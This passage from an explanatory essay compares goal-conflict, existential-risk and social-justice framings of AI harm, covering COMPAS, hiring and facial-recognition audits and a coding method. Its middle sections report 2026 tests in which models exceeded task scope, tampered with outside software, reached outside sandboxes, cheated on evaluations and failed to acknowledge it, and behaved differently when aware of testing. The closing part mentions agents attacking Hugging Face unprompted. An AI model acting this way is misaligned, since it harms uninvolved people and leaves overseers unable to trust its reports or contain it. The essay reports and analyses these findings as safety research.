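The next case removes the uncertainty and adds a second group of people. Once safety has its three units, customers get a point for each unit of speed. Residents along the route get a point for each unit of safety and nothing for speed. Asking the groups what they want won't help, because both have already answered truthfully. If the software adds up their points with equal weight, every split with at least three units of safety scores ten. Giving customers slightly more weight produces seven units of speed and three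 of safety, while giving residents slightly more produces ten units of safety and no deliveries. Better engineering can't settle which weights are right, because that depends on how much each group's interests should count.

### Three conflicts under one word

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". This definition covers conflict between a system and its designer. The remedies for such conflict are technical: better objectives, better training, tests, monitoring and a working off switch.

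A system can be perfectly aligned in that sense and still endanger people. If the delivery company cares only about its customers, software that obeys the company will put the residents at risk. The designer's goals conflict with the public's, and making the software more obedient would make things worse for the residents. They need legal protection or a say in how the software is used.

Both conflicts arise when a developer assesses the danger of its own models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses a risk that the public shares, and argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models covered is unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked from the report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of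 the review, but it redacted nothing and METR kept its conclusions, so there is no sign that Anthropic suppressed anything. METR expects different terms in future.

Even a candid assessment of misalignment risk involves a lot of judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from its newest model is low, but describes such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a line.

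Developers, or states, can also be in conflict with one another. Suppose two companies each divide ten units between speed and safety. The faster one wins the whole market, and a tie gives each an even chance. Both begin with five units of speed and five of safety. If one moves a single unit from safety to speed, it wins outright, so the other has to follow. They continue until both have put all ten units into speed. Each still has an even chance of winning, but neither has any safety left. Both would have been better off staying at five, but a company that stayed there alone would have lost the market.

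Correcting the objective of either company's AI would not stop this race, because each system is doing what its owner wants. The companies need a limit that binds them both, and a way for each to check that the other is keeping to it. States face the same difficulty, and no court has authority over them. But a race need not end with zero safety. If accidents ruin the company that causes them, or if buyers avoid unsafe products, each competitor has its own reason to stop before that point. The pressure is greatest when the winner gains a great deal and most of the harm falls on other people.

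### Harms that nobody intends

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They ask whether an identifiable group created the technology, whether it expected a major effect on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, and whether it meant to do harm. The result is six types:

1. **Diffusion of responsibility:** many people built the technology, and nobody is mainly accountable.
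2. **Bigger than expected:** the creators didn't foresee a large effect at all, as when a research prototype leaks.
3. **Worse than expected:** the creators hoped for a large benefit and were wrong.
4. **Wilful indifference:** the creators foresaw harm and accepted it as a side effect of profit or influence.
5. **Criminal weaponisation.**
6. **State weaponisation.**

Harm is the aim only in the last two types, apart from some uses of AI by states in law enforcement. WISeR is hard to classify because its type depends on what its designers expected. It would be type 3 if they believed the pay formula would mostly stop waste, and type 4 if they expected patients to suffer and went ahead. An outsider who knows everything about the contract still can't tell which it is.

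Critch and Russell's example of the first type is the "flash crash" of 2010. Stock-trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage. No company had planned a crash, and an inspector who examined any one algorithm alone might have found nothing wrong.

Their longer example is a fictional story in which companies adopt software that helps managers, then software that replaces them. Fully automated companies work faster and charge less, so companies that keep human staff either automate too or fail. The automated companies find it quickest to trade with one another, until mining, construction, transport and manufacturing form a "production web" that no longer needs human workers or customers. For years people are better off. By the time the web begins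 to use up farmland and drinking water, people depend on it for their basic needs and can't agree on when or how to shut it down.

This story resembles gradual disempowerment but focuses more on how competition drives each step. It requires regulators to fail for a long time, and Critch and Russell point out that regulators have done better with food safety. Small amounts of lead in food cause slow damage that no single shopper could detect, and the US Food and Drug Administration protects people by testing products and requiring records. When they wrote, no US agency had comparable powers over algorithms.

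### What recent tests found

Stronger evidence of conflict between systems and their designers came in 2026. In July, UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to tamper with software maintained by someone unconnected to the test. UK AISI reports no real-world harm.

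Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

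Anthropic found four more incidents in its own records, all in hacking exercises built by the same partner. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

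Neither UK AISI's figure of nine in 43 nor Anthropic's figure of four in 481 million is the rate at which Claude misbehaves in ordinary use, though someone could quote the first to alarm people or the second to reassure them. UK AISI's runs combined a hacking task, a live connection and disabled safeguards, while Anthropic's search included many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking.

Milder rule-breaking is common. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, UK AISI used a language model to search the full record of each attempt at its hacking tasks for forbidden shortcuts. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, and the true rates may be higher because the reviewing model can miss cases. When asked about it afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. More capable models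 did not cheat more often. UK AISI concludes that training methods matter as well as capability, but warns that a more capable model could do more damage while cheating at the same rate.

By November Anthropic had reported better results. It ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files and networks a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

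That is a large improvement, but the figure depends on what counts as a failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside them. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. The scenarios are deliberately tempting, so these rates would probably be lower in everyday work.

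### Why good behaviour in a test is weak evidence

Models can often tell when they are being tested, so their behavior in tests may not match their behavior in real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied one open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes could distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use, so the information was present inside the model whether or not it appeared in the answer.

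Newer measurements come from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, which quotes UK AISI's tests of an earlier Claude model, and from cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which quotes Anthropic's. They count different things:

| Model | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release version | Cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
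| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice | 43% (32–36% for three earlier models) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluations the model correctly identified | 80% (72% for its predecessor) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which the model disclosed that awareness | 2.3% (11% for its predecessor) |

A model that suspects a test almost everywhere, including in real work, might behave much the same in tests and real work, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to know how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use, and whether its behaviour changes when the suspicion is absent. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about the direction or size of that effect.

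A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the results in either direction. A model that expects a grader may behave better than it would in real use. But Mythos 5 often treated its targets as simulated, and a model that believes nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it would among people it recognised as real. This is a poor excuse for the July results, because the targets were real and the model's reasons for doubting this were invalid. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

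The fall from 39% to 3.1% has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have trained the behaviour away, the newer model may be better at recognising this kind of test, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explains the better behaviour of the models after Mythos 5. A funder should therefore treat the new figure as evidence of progress under test conditions, and give more weight to monitoring in real use and to tests that give the model no sign that it is being tested.

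### Software is not a person

Many critics object to words like "goal", "cheat" and "want" because they suggest a mind with intentions. Often the words are only shorthand. The delivery software has no desires, but describing it as "trying to maximise speed" lets a reader correctly predict that it will neglect safety. UK AISI states that it uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

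The shorthand is misleading when people use it to draw conclusions that only a real, lasting goal would support. Omohundro's argument applies only to a system that pursues the same goal over time, both in and out of tests. Mythos 5 would write that an attack would harm real people and then carry it out, which looks more like behaviour that varies with the situation than like a stable plan. The July incident is good evidence that a capable model will sometimes do serious harm in pursuit of a narrow task, but much weaker evidence that the model has goals of its own.

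Critics also object, reasonably, that describing what "the AI" did hides the people responsible. "Claude attacked a stranger's software," for example, leaves out the officials who turned on the internet connection and the company that trained the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. An account of the incidents should therefore cover both the people's responsibility and the need to train the models differently.

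When a writer attributes a goal to an AI system, an editor can ask who chose that goal, who put the system to work, who gains if it succeeds, and who could have stopped it. If none of the answers are in the text, the writer has probably left out the people who could fix the problem.

### Conflict without catastrophe, and catastrophe without conflict

Most goal conflicts are small. The boat circled until somebody noticed. Patients waited weeks for a procedure, which is a real harm, but officials can measure and correct it. A conflict becomes catastrophic only if the system has enough power to do enormous damage and nobody can intervene in time. The tests of 2026 show that goal conflicts are real and frequent. The existential-risk case depends on whether a future system could defeat every attempt to stop it, and the tests provide much less evidence about that.

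A catastrophe can also happen when everyone's objectives agree. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. The system's designers, the officers who used it and everyone who would have died in a nuclear war all wanted accurate warnings, so Petrov would have been helped by better sensors and more time but not by a better-chosen objective.

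Misuse is a mixed case. A model that helps a terrorist design a weapon does exactly what its user asks, so the user is in conflict with the victims but not with the model. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully would make that danger worse. An official who finds "misalignment" near the top of a list of risks should therefore check which conflict the term refers to before funding a remedy.

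## Stating the social-justice case

The residents along the delivery company's route could not protect themselves by saying what they wanted, because the company decided how much their safety counted. People who adopt the social-justice framing see this as the main problem with AI. They argue that AI systems tend to perpetuate inequality because they learn from the records of unequal societies and then make decisions in them. In their view, the harm falls first on people with the least power to object, such as a defendant who can't find out how software scored him, while the companies that profit from AI have a lot of influence over which dangers governments worry about. They conclude that governments should prioritize addressing documented harms and changing who makes the decisions.

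For a decade, auditors have checked whether AI systems treat groups differently. Companies' influence is much harder to measure. The social-justice case also needs a value judgement, usually that harm to people who are already badly off deserves extra weight.

### COMPAS, Gender Shades and "Stochastic Parrots"

American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. One such product, COMPAS, gives each person a score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of the white ones. It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, giving a low score to 48%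 of those who did reoffend, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a higher score meant much the same for both races. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' numbers were right, but they defined fairness differently.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. A single accuracy figure for all faces would have hidden most of that difference.

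The third landmark, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), was about language models. It argued that huge collections of web text overrepresent dominant viewpoints and contain biases that could harm marginalised groups. It recommended that developers consider the environmental and financial costs before building a model, and document their data carefully instead of "ingesting everything on the web". According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, which takes the critics' side, Google fired Timnit Gebru from the leadership of its ethics team after she refused to take her name off the paper. Google maintained that she had resigned. Many critics concluded that a company can't be trusted to employ the people who judge its products.

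### Why a test can't be fair in every way

Suppose a court uses a test to predict who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 50% will reoffend, and in group B, 20%. The test has 70% precision in both groups, meaning that 70% of the people it flags do reoffend. It also misses 30% of reoffenders in both groups. This sounds fair, but the people who would not have reoffended fare very differently:

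| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the test flags | 350 | 140 |
| Other people the test flags by mistake | 150 | 60 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5% |

Someone in group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to get a false flag as the same kind of person in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

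false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the share of the group that will reoffend. For group A the formula gives 1 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7, or 30%. For group B the first term is 0.25, so the result is 7.5%. If p differs between the groups, at least one of the other three rates must differ too, unless the test makes no mistakes.

The court can choose which one. If it leaves the test for group B alone, it has these options for group A:

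| What the court makes equal | What then differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | Miss rate | 82.5% | 30% |
| Miss rate and false-positive rate | Precision | 90% | 70% |

A judge who wants a flag to mean the same thing for everybody will insist on equal precision. People in group A who will never reoffend will want equal false-positive rates. Future victims of crime in group A have reason to object if the test misses 82.5% of the reoffenders around them. Equal miss rates and equal false-positive rates would suit all of them better, but would require a much more accurate test for group A, which the court may not have. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and choosing between these measures is a political decision about who will bear the mistakes.

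The choice also depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.7 months more than their counterparts in group B. If a flag brings an extra nurse, as with the hospital software that underestimated how ill Black patients were, a false positive does little harm and missed cases matter most.

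The formula is not a complete answer to ProPublica, though defenders of COMPAS sometimes treat it as one. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance was unavoidable at equal precision, but it didn't have to be as large as it was. If COMPAS had missed 28% of white reoffenders, as it did with Black ones, and kept its precision, the white false-positive rate would have been about 32%, and the gap would have been 13 percentage points instead of 21.

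The 51% and 39% figures are also open to question. ProPublica counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them again. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, they will arrest more of the people there who break the law, and the data will exaggerate the difference between the groups.

### What recent audits found about hiring

The largest recent audit, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which used the same company, pymetrics, to screen applicants. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and software recommended those who played like the employer's current staff. The audit applied the test that US regulators use, under which a group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's.

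Overall, pymetrics passed the test, recommending 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and 10.6% of jobs failed it for Black applicants. Those jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

An average can easily hide this. If one job accepts 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants, and another accepts 60% and 50%, then with equal numbers of applicants the combined ratio is 0.91. That passes, even though the ratio at the first job is 0.67.

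Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model, and the games did not explicitly include information about race or gender. The software learned from current employees, so a mostly white workforce could be one source of the difference, but the audit doesn't establish the cause. The data ends in 2022, and only 40% of applicants reported their race.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics received no recommendation for any of them, more than chance would predict. An applicant would have to apply for 25 jobs to get the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether shared software shuts people out. If every firm hires the best candidate still available, someone whom one firm passes over may be the best one left for the next.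 That is a good reply when firms rank their candidates, but it is weaker for pymetrics, which used a fixed cut-off, so an applicant below it gained nothing when stronger candidates found jobs elsewhere.

Language models can screen applications too, and their biases have changed quickly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in their names. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. By comparison, an earlier experiment with about 83,000 applications to large American companies found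 a 1.6-point gap in favour of white names.

This is evidence against the idea that models can only repeat the prejudices in their training data. Gao and colleagues think later stages of training probably changed the models' behaviour. They consider a bias in favour of Black candidates unfair too.

A zero average may hide differences between jobs, as it did with pymetrics. In a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average gender gap in later screening was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. Even after the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could identify the intended gender 81% of the time,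 so deleting "he" and "she" isn't enough to make an application anonymous.

Both experiments used invented candidates, so they don't show how many real people missed out on jobs. American courts may soon have to consider that question. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Most of the largest US companies use Workday's screening software.

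### What recent audits found about policing and health

British police use software to compare pictures of unknown suspects with some 19 million custody photographs, running about 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory measured how often the software returned the wrong person when the person searched for wasn't in the database. At one of the lower settings, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

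In its *Summary* (2025) of the tests, Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, acknowledged a bias "in a limited set of circumstances". It argued that human checks protect the public, because a trained user and an investigating officer must review every potential match and look for other evidence. It also bought a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups.

Police inspectors have since found weaknesses in those checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), drawing on a *Guardian* story, reports that some investigators did not know that a match wasn't evidence, and that officers relied on one too heavily in a small number of cases. The inspectors also reported that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In a letter published by the UK Parliament,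 a committee mentioned allegations that police had wrongly arrested minority men after false matches, in one case after the laboratory's report.

Unequal treatment can also begin before the software runs. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for the face. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers chose to scan in 2025, but only about 7% of the local population. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), again based on the *Guardian*, reports that they were scanned at four times the rate of white people. Measured against local arrests, 11% of which involve ethnic minorities, the difference is about two and a half times. There were only 271 scans, and the figures don't show whether officers had good reasons for each one. A perfectly accurate algorithm would not correct this imbalance,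 because officers choose whom to scan.

The evidence on health and welfare is older or less complete. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) cites research from 2021 in which AI failed to diagnose disease in chest X-rays of patients from under-served groups, and research from 2018 that found bias in software that screens reports of child abuse. The WISeR records don't break down Medicare's delays by race or income. An official can't assume that what auditors found in hiring is also true of hospitals or benefits offices, and should ask for that breakdown before ranking those risks.

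### Who decides

The facial-recognition records also give some of the clearest evidence about who makes the decisions. Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The deputy head of the national data-protection regulator complained in ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told the regulator until late November 2025, despite regular meetings with the Home Office. At 25,000 searches a month, police would have run more than 300,000 searches between those dates. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and got permission to use the biased one. The people at higher risk of a false match had no part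 in that decision.

A more accurate facial recognition system would not satisfy every critic. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces in public. The trial produced one false match, an excellent error rate, but the scans did not directly lead to any arrests. A critic of surveillance would still object that police checked half a million people they had no reason to suspect.

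Social-justice advocates connect such cases to power concentration, the accumulation of wealth, control or political influence by those who own or command AI. When 156 employers use one screening company, a single design decision can affect applicants to all of them. Advocates also object to burdens that customers never see. Bender and colleagues raised the environmental harm of large models in 2021, and campaigners have since taken up data centres' electricity and water use and the conditions of workers who prepare training data.

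In 2025 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, applied this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI is about to cure cancer and solve climate change, almost any expense or harm involved in building it looks acceptable. The promise attracts investment, most of which pays for computing power and data that a few companies already dominate. Authority over hospitals and schools then shifts from nurses and parents to technical experts. According to AI Now, warnings about extinction have a similar effect, because they also present the technology as all-powerful and encourage governments to race against China.

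This is a good explanation of why companies might welcome such talk, but it isn't evidence that the talk is wrong. A company that sells flood barriers benefits from flood warnings even when the warnings are accurate. The warnings about AI also don't all come from companies. Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw a real chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, makes a more philosophical criticism. In September 2025 Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out its position on priorities. They take long-term risks seriously but reject the usual way of ranking them, for three reasons:

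- Forecasters often treat superintelligence as inevitable, so the debate moves on to how to control it, and nobody asks whether people want it.
- A survey of experts' guesses is not like a record of coin flips. Multiplying such guesses by trillions of future lives gives a precise answer to a question nobody understands that well.
- The calculation looks neutral because almost everyone opposes extinction. But it leaves out dignity and rights, which don't convert easily into numbers, and so favours one moral theory over others.

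They propose to begin with people's rights, involve those affected, and assess how each system changes the balance of power. They also argue that longtermism suits Silicon Valley because the risks it emphasizes "don't threaten current business models". This last claim is too strong. The US government's suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that fear of what advanced AI could do can lose a company customers.

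Müller and Spielkamp's criticism of the arithmetic is more persuasive, but it applies mainly to calculations that include future generations. Even if future generations are left out, a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive is a very large expected loss. The objection to false precision applies to the 1% figure, but not to the idea that a real chance of killing everyone would matter a great deal. Müller and Spielkamp also offer no rule for deciding which of two rights violations to prevent when there is only enough money to prevent one.

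### Three objections

Some of the best-known social-justice writing has underestimated AI. In 2025, AI Now wrote of "the shallowness of today's AI models", cited scholars who argue that AI can only remix what people have made, and relied on a survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to maintain that these systems are shallow or can't produce anything new. Officials who relied on AI Now's description would have prepared for less capable systems than the ones that now exist.

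But the social-justice case doesn't depend on AI being weak. Software that works well can make surveillance cheaper and give its owners more power over workers, so greater capability makes power concentration a more serious concern. Advocates who accept this can drop the predictions about AGI and still make nearly the same case.

Rapid progress is a bigger problem for the rule that documented harm should come first, because documenting harm is slow. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2026 on what pymetrics had done between 2018 and 2022. British police had used their face-search software for more than a decade, with an upgrade in 2021, before the public learned of the tests in December 2025. A government that waits for such evidence will often be regulating products that companies have already replaced. Governments should require that auditors get access to a system before it goes into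 wide use. They should also be willing to act before harm is documented, though documentation should give them more confidence.

Engineers also object that they can't program "justice". They can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once, and no measure captures who holds power. Bohdal and colleagues add that most methods for making a model fair stop working when conditions change, for example when a hospital uses a different brand of scanner from the one that produced the training images. Deleting race or gender from the data isn't enough either, because other details reveal them.

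Many of the demands, however, are for lawmakers and other institutions to meet rather than engineers. A legislature can require a company to explain a rejection, an agency can offer an appeal, and a police force can raise the threshold for a match. The four-fifths rule is crude, but an auditor can apply it in an afternoon once a company hands over the data. The British Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog. It is harder to know what to do when affected groups disagree, as group A's potential victims and its wrongly flagged members might. Giving everyone a say makes the decision more legitimate but doesn't determine what it should be.

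The third objection is that extinction would be unjust too. It would kill billions of people who never used AI, earned nothing from it and had no vote on whether to build it. Anyone who cares about who bears the harm and who decides therefore has a strong reason to care about extinction. Most social-justice writers can accept this point. They usually reply that addressing a definite injustice today shouldn't have to wait for a speculative one, and that people with power over AI companies now would be better placed to stop a dangerous system later. Whether attention to extinction takes anything away from work on present harms is a separate factual question.

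### Could unfair AI cause a collapse?

Bohdal and colleagues try to connect the two concerns directly. A biased system makes biased decisions, which become data that a new system learns from. For example, if software gives one group longer prison sentences, its members may find it harder to return to normal life and may reoffend more. The next version of the software learns to treat the group as riskier. Bias in hiring, health and education can add to the harm until people protest. If institutions depend on the software too much to remove it, protest may turn into violence, especially where climate change is already causing hardship. Civil wars in enough countries could endanger civilisation.

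In Bohdal and colleagues' simple model, bias compounds like interest. Bias that grows by 10% each round is about 2.6 times as large after ten rounds, while bias that shrinks by 10% each round falls to about a third of its original size. They expect it to grow in most cases. Gao and colleagues' results don't fit a steady rate of growth, since the race gap in OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to favouring Black ones and then to almost nothing. But those models didn't learn from their own hiring decisions, so the loop that Bohdal and colleagues describe could still occur in courts or hospitals where nobody corrects it.

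Müller and Spielkamp suggest a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, the weakened democracy can't coordinate, and society therefore fails to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as collapse through misaligned AI. They also claim that longtermists neglect such chains, but acknowledge that this claim needs more research. Nobody has measured how likely each step is. If each of the three had a one-in-five chance, the probability of the whole chain would be 0.8%. A funder might take that seriously, but would have to rely on the kind of speculative arithmetic that Müller and Spielkamp criticise.

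Social-justice advocates therefore have reason to be careful with this argument. It may persuade a funder who cares mostly about extinction to pay for audits of hiring software or police databases. But that funder would stop paying if the risk of collapse turned out to be tiny, even though an applicant rejected by biased software would have been treated just as unfairly.

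## Telling which framing a text uses

Bohdal and colleagues' argument starts with biased software and ends with the collapse of civilisation, so it belongs to two framings. Many texts about AI mix framings, and a hurried reader can easily classify one by its headline or its most alarming word. Social scientists guard against this by coding, which means asking the same written questions about every text and recording the words that support each answer.

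### The procedure

An official or editor can do this with a spreadsheet and one colleague.

1. Choose the texts by a rule fixed in advance, such as every opinion piece about AI risk in four newspapers during September. Someone who picks from memory will probably pick the most extreme ones. Read each text in full, since editors often write the headlines.
2. Ask Entman's four questions. What is the problem, what caused it, who did wrong, and what should people do about it? Copy out the words behind each answer, and leave a blank where the writer gives none.
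3. Note whom or what the writer describes as acting, when the harm comes, and what the writer offers as evidence.
4. Mark every framing the writer uses, then the main one. "None of these" is an allowed answer.
5. Have a second person code the same texts without seeing the first person's answers, and compare.

Coders need to agree on some rules before they start. In a news story, they need to code the reporter's own words separately from quotations. A writer who mentions extinction only to dismiss it isn't using the existential-risk framing. The hardest cases are usually complaints about profit. The framing is goal conflict if the writer objects to an incentive that pushes a company towards harm, and social justice if the objection is that some people lose while others gain and make the decisions, though many writers object to both.

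### How much agreement is enough

Suppose two people each choose the main framing of 20 texts, with these invented results:

| | Second coder: existential | Second coder: goal conflict | Second coder: social justice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: existential | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| First coder: goal conflict | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| First coder: social justice | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

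They agree on 16 texts, or 80%. Some of that could be luck. The first coder chose "existential" for 50% of the texts and the second for 40%, so if both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "existential" for 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of the texts. The same sum gives 9% for goal conflict and 6% for social justice, which makes 35% in all. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, removes this chance agreement:

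kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.69

The coders reached 69% of the agreement possible beyond chance, a score of 0.69. Under a common convention, scores from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, though the cut-offs are arbitrary. The score is also rough because it comes from only 20 texts. Its approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.42 to 0.96.

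The table is more useful than the single number for improving the coding. Half of the disagreements are over texts that the first coder called existential and the second called social justice, so the coders should reread those texts and sharpen the definitions of the two framings.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every text gets the same answer. Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 texts uses the existential-risk framing. If each coder answers yes 90 times and they agree on 90 texts, kappa is only 0.44, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa is this low even though the raw agreement is higher than before, so it's best to report both figures. When texts can have several framings, the coders can answer a yes-or-no question about each framing and calculate a separate kappa for it.

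None of this shows that the coders are right, since two people with the same prejudice will agree closely. It helps to choose coders with different sympathies.

### Coxon, Amodei and their critics

The dispute of autumn 2026 began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that both were racing to build AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes his explanation that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but believe no rival would be as responsible. Stanciuc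 (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

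On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive joined in with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet. He commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and calls for limits agreed first among companies in democracies and then between governments worldwide.

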